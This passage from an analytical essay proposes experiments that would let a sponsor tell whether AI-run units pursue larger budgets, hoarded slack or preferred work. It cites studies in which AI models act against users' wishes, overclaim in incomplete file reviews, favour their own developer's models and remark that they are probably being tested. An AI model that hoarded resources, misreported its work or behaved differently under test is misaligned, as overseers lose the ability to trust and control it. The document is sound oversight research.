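An orchestrator would give evidence of a motive if it kept handing off routine work when it could have done better by itself and nobody had told it to delegate. Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators don't meet this description. They chose to delegate most questions and did worse than a single agent, but delegating was their best option because they had no search tool, and models that relied on memory got only 1 percent of the recent facts right.

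## What would tell the three motives apart in an AI-run unit?

To tell whether an AI-run unit pursues growth, slack or a particular kind of work, its sponsor would have to create situations where those aims lead to different choices. The tests below are proposals, and their predictions are inferences from the three models.

| | Budget-maximizer | Slack-seeker | Bureau-shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | The largest the sponsor will grant | More than the work needs | May shrink when unwanted tasks leave |
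| Output | More than is worth its cost | The efficient amount, or more if the unit also values output | Less of the unwanted work |
| Cost per unit of output | The minimum, unless the budget has peaked | Above the minimum | No clear prediction |
| Unused reserves | None, unless the budget has peaked | Large, if the unit may keep them | No clear prediction |
| Share of work done in-house | High where work brings funding | High where work brings slack | Falls |
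| Mix of tasks | Tasks that bring the most funding | Tasks whose cost is hard to check | Tasks the unit prefers |

The last row is useful only if the sponsor already knows which tasks the unit prefers, and AI models seem to differ in this. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and found a weak preference for easier ones. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that newer model tended to prefer difficult tasks that gave it more autonomy. Bureau-shaping would therefore predict that Opus 4 sheds hard work and Mythos Preview sheds easy work. The sponsor should measure a unit's preferences before the test, because otherwise it could explain any mix of tasks afterwards by saying the unit must have preferred them.

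### A proposed test: lower the unit's costs

Suppose a better method cuts the cost of each unit of the original example bureau's output by 10, so that c falls from 20 to 10. The budget-maximizer's output, (a − c) / (b + d), then rises from 80/2 = 40 units to 90/2 = 45. An official who wants only slack produces half as much in both cases.

| Motive | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
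| Largest budget | 40 → 45 | 2,400 → 2,475 | 2,400 → 2,475 | 0 → 0 |
| Output and slack equally | 26.7 → 30 | 1,956 → 2,100 | 1,244 → 1,200 | 711 → 900 |
| Slack only | 20 → 22.5 | 1,600 → 1,743.75 | 800 → 731.25 | 800 → 1,012.5 |

Output rises by 12.5 percent in every row, so its growth doesn't help identify the motive. Budget growth is misleading, because the slack-seeker's budget rises by about 144 and the budget-maximizer's by only 75. This is the opposite of what Niskanen wrote in 1975, that changes in cost affect the budget less when slack matters more to the official's rewards. The slack-seeker's budget grows more because it starts at 20 units, where the sponsor still values another unit at about 60, while the budget-maximizer starts at 40, where another unit is worth only about 20.

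The motives differ in where the saving goes. The budget-maximizer spends all of its larger budget on output. The slack-seeker asks for more money even though it could do more work than before for less. To see this, the sponsor must estimate the minimum cost before and after the change by testing copies of the agents.

Falling compute prices make the test practical. AI developers often cut their prices or release a cheaper model of similar ability, so a unit's costs can drop on a known date while its tasks stay the same. A sponsor could also create a drop by charging randomly chosen units less per token. Any difference between those units and the rest would then be hard to attribute to a busy month or a change in the work. The sponsor would need to let the units propose new budgets and to promise not to take back the savings during the test.

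The price cut should be small, because a large one could make a budget-maximizer look like a slack-seeker. Cheaper tokens would lower d as well as c. If both fell by half, the budget-maximizer would stop at 50 units, where its budget peaks at 2,500. The work would cost 1,750, leaving a surplus of 750. In the example, a surplus appears when the price falls by more than about 29 percent.

If a unit has a fixed allotment, the sponsor can still watch what it does with the tokens it saves. With 2,400 tokens, the fall in c would let the unit produce about 44 units of output instead of 40. A unit that values output should produce the extra four, while a slack-seeker should still deliver 40 and keep the 400 tokens it saves.

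### A proposed choice between three offers

The sponsor could also let the unit choose its own terms. Suppose a unit completes 20 tasks for 1,600, twice the minimum cost. The sponsor says this arrangement will end and offers three replacements.

| Offer | Tasks | Budget | Minimum cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Audit | 20 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Transfer | 12 | 384 | 384 | 0 |

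Under the growth offer, the unit gets a larger budget in return for more output. Under the audit, it keeps the same tasks and receives their minimum cost, as found by testing, plus 200 to use as it likes. Under the transfer, another unit takes over eight routine tasks and their budget. For these figures, routine tasks are assumed to cost the same as the others.

A budget-maximizer should choose growth. A slack-seeker should choose the audit, which would take most of its current slack, because the other offers would leave it with none. A bureau-shaper should choose the transfer if it would rather not do the eight tasks. The audit would save the sponsor money if it cost less than 600, the difference between the old and new budgets.

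A single choice would not prove much, because a unit with no interest in slack might accept the audit as a good deal for the sponsor. The sponsor should repeat the offers with the spare 200 attached to the transfer instead of the audit. A slack-seeking unit should then switch to the transfer, and the other units should choose as before.

A unit that values output for its own sake would also choose growth. To distinguish it from a budget-maximizer, the sponsor needs to offer an option with more output but a smaller budget, which is possible when production is cheap. In the earlier case where d is 0.25, a budget-maximizer should prefer producing 50 units of output for 2,500 to producing 64 for 2,304, and a unit that values output should prefer the reverse.

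The offers have to be real, because a model's stated preferences can predict its behavior poorly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used to build it. But the paper also reports a gap between these orderly preferences and the models' behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than stated preferences did.

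### A proposed test of delegation

Bureau-shaping is harder to test, because delegating a task usually changes its cost or its chance of success. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), a system of specialized agents delegated 10.5 percent of easy tasks, 25.5 percent of medium ones and 41.5 percent of hard ones, whereas Dunleavy's officials would have delegated the easy work. This doesn't show that the agents preferred easy work, since 83.5 percent of the delegated tasks went to a more accurate agent.

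A better test would use tasks that cost the same and succeed equally often whether the orchestrator keeps them or delegates them:

1. The sponsor has the orchestrator and a subagent each do many routine tasks and many open-ended ones, deciding at random who does which. It records how often they succeed and what they cost, including the cost of writing instructions and checking the subagent's answer.
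2. It keeps the kinds of task on which both succeed equally often, and adjusts the price of the subagent's tokens until both ways of doing the work cost the same.
3. It tells the orchestrator these figures and removes any instructions about when to delegate. It scores the finished work in the same way whoever did it.
4. It gives the orchestrator a random mixture of the two kinds of task and records which ones it keeps.

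Suppose every task uses 10,000 tokens and succeeds 80 percent of the time, whether the orchestrator does it or delegates it. An orchestrator that only maximizes its score might keep everything or delegate everything out of habit, but it has no reason to treat open-ended tasks differently from routine ones. If it keeps 80 percent of the open-ended tasks and 30 percent of the routine ones, token use and success rates cannot explain the difference. The difference could still come from a habit learned in training or from a wrong estimate of its own ability.

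The sponsor could then lower the subagent's success rate on routine tasks. If the orchestrator knows that the rate has dropped to 70 percent and still delegates these tasks, it is giving up 10 percentage points of success to avoid doing them itself. This would be fairly strong evidence of bureau-shaping.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which researchers set the accuracy of an algorithm and a human expert and had language models bet on one of them. The models' bets showed different biases from their survey answers. The researchers also caution that such biases may be features of the text the models produce rather than preferences the models hold.

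The random assignment in the first step matters because agents that choose to delegate may differ from those that don't. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 could decide for themselves whether to delegate. Among their incomplete reviews, 56 percent of those done with subagents explicitly claimed too much, compared with 74 percent of those done without. When the researchers controlled who delegated, a slightly different measure of misleading reviews was higher with delegation. Smyth and colleagues warn that the first comparison does not isolate the effect of delegation, because the models' choices varied with the task.

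The first step also takes many runs. About 500 by the orchestrator and 500 by the subagent on each kind of task would give a margin of error of about five percentage points on the difference between their success rates. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the skills of 11 models and then let each decide whether to delegate and to whom. This is a good starting point for the proposed test, but some of the measurements rest on very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed nine of 11 tasks that required following a policy, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 98 percent.

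*DecisionBench* also shows why the third step is necessary. Orchestrators picked the best model for the skill in 14.2 percent of delegations when they saw only the other models' names, and in 29.5 percent when they could look up the models' records. An orchestrator that lacks information about the other models' skills may delegate badly even if it has no preference for any kind of work. GPT-5.5 chose models from its own developer 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though it delegated only 52 times. It may simply have recognized the names, so the sponsor should hide them.

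Hidden instructions could invalidate the test. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells an orchestrator to keep work that is too hard to delegate well or closely tied to the rest of the task. An orchestrator that followed this prompt would look like a bureau-shaper.

### How to rule out innocent explanations

A unit with spare tokens may be saving them for a busy month. Suppose each task needs 1 million tokens, and the unit receives 10 tasks in some months and 30 in others, without warning. It needs an allotment of 30 million to cover a busy month, so it leaves 20 million unused in a quiet one. The sponsor could test for this by sending exactly 20 tasks every month. A prudent unit would then give up 10 million tokens, while a slack-seeker would try to justify keeping them.

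To judge this, the sponsor needs logs of how many tasks arrived and how often the unit drew on its reserve. It also needs a benchmark token count for each kind of task, based on repeated runs, because the same task can take far more tokens on one run than on another. Ye and Tan propose contracts that count input, reasoning and output tokens separately. The task largely determines the input, so unnecessary use should appear mainly in the reasoning and output tokens.

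A unit's budget can grow because its workload does. If its tasks rise from 50 to 75 and its budget from 100 million tokens to 150 million, it still uses 2 million per task. The sponsor would learn more by cutting the workload back to 50 tasks. A unit that was only keeping up with demand would need 100 million tokens again, while a budget-maximizer would look for new tasks to justify the other 50 million. The logs must record who asked for each task so that the sponsor can tell outside demand from work the unit found for itself.

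An orchestrator may delegate routine work to save money, because its subagents run on a cheaper model. If so, it should delegate less when the sponsor makes their tokens as expensive as its own. The sponsor should compare the full cost of delegating with the full cost of the orchestrator doing the work itself, since a cheap subagent can become expensive if the orchestrator has to correct its work.

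Unclear instructions could explain any of these patterns. A unit told to finish its tasks as reliably as possible might keep spare tokens because nobody told it to return them. If adding a sentence to its instructions makes it return them, the original instructions are enough to explain the hoarding. The unit may still have had a use for slack but given the new instruction more weight.

The way researchers build a test can also create a false result. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied when AI models act against people's wishes. At first they typically saw no such behavior, so they changed their scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a researcher rewrites a scenario 20 times until a unit hoards tokens, then removes token carryover. Hoarding will probably fall even if carryover had nothing to do with it, because the researcher picked a version in which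 hoarding happened to be high.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by judging each change across random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. Someone testing the three motives could do the same, then stop changing the scenario and collect new runs for the actual comparison.

### How far can behavior identify a motive?

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested whether computer programs could infer motives from behavior when the researchers already knew the true motives. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a grid of rooms. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks. Programs trained on the characters' behavior identified the motive 98 to 100 percent of the time but the moral outlook only 34 percent.

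Motives were easy to identify because they led to different actions. A character that wanted wealth kept collecting resources. Moral outlooks were harder to identify because the same action could have several reasons. For example, one wealth-seeking character submitted to an inspection by guards and said that it might find something valuable there. Someone who saw only the action might have thought the character respected the law.

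The three motives in an AI-run unit overlap more than Starace and Soule's four, since budget-maximizers and slack-seekers both ask for more money. Starace and Soule also assigned the motives themselves, and their programs did worse on behavior produced by other language models. A sponsor could use the same method by instructing some units to maximize their budgets, others to keep slack, and others to do only the work they prefer. If the proposed tests could not tell these units apart, they would be of little use on a unit whose motive is unknown.

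Even perfect records of past behavior can leave a motive uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has exact success rates for each in ordinary patients. The AI could understand the disease in either of two ways that fit everything observers have seen. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI would expect the first treatment to succeed 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent under one understanding, but 80 and 40 percent under the other. It would therefore choose opposite treatments in the two cases, and observers couldn't tell from its record which one it would choose.

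The same could happen with budgets. A unit that has never been able to carry tokens into the next month may spend them all on output, either because it values output or because it has no way to keep slack. Bellot and colleagues show that past behavior can rule out some choices in a new situation, especially when similar situations were common before. A sponsor that plans to allow carryover should therefore test the unit under that rule first.

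A unit's beliefs also complicate the comparison. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard. We can usually tell what she believes from what she does next, because we know she wants to get in. We often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model. A unit that asks for twice the tokens it needs may want slack, or it may think the work is harder than it is. Telling it the benchmark cost would help separate these explanations, because a unit that had made an honest mistake should lower its request.

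*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when agents' results depend on one another, their beliefs about the other agents matter too. An agent might request extra compute only because it expects the others to do so. Because models' preferences may also be unstable, a sponsor should repeat each test with different wording and on different days before treating the result as a lasting feature of the unit.

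The largest of these studies shows how difficult it is to infer motives from behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Models acted against people's wishes more often when they had a goal that conflicted with those wishes, but whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for the results, although they may have missed the clues about what would work.

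In one scenario, recent Claude models often failed to send an email the user had requested, but only when their goal conflicted with the user's. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask for clarification, which had looked like sabotage. Some models also remarked that they were probably being tested. A sponsor could reduce this suspicion by making the three offers during a real budget round, with tasks the unit would have done anyway.
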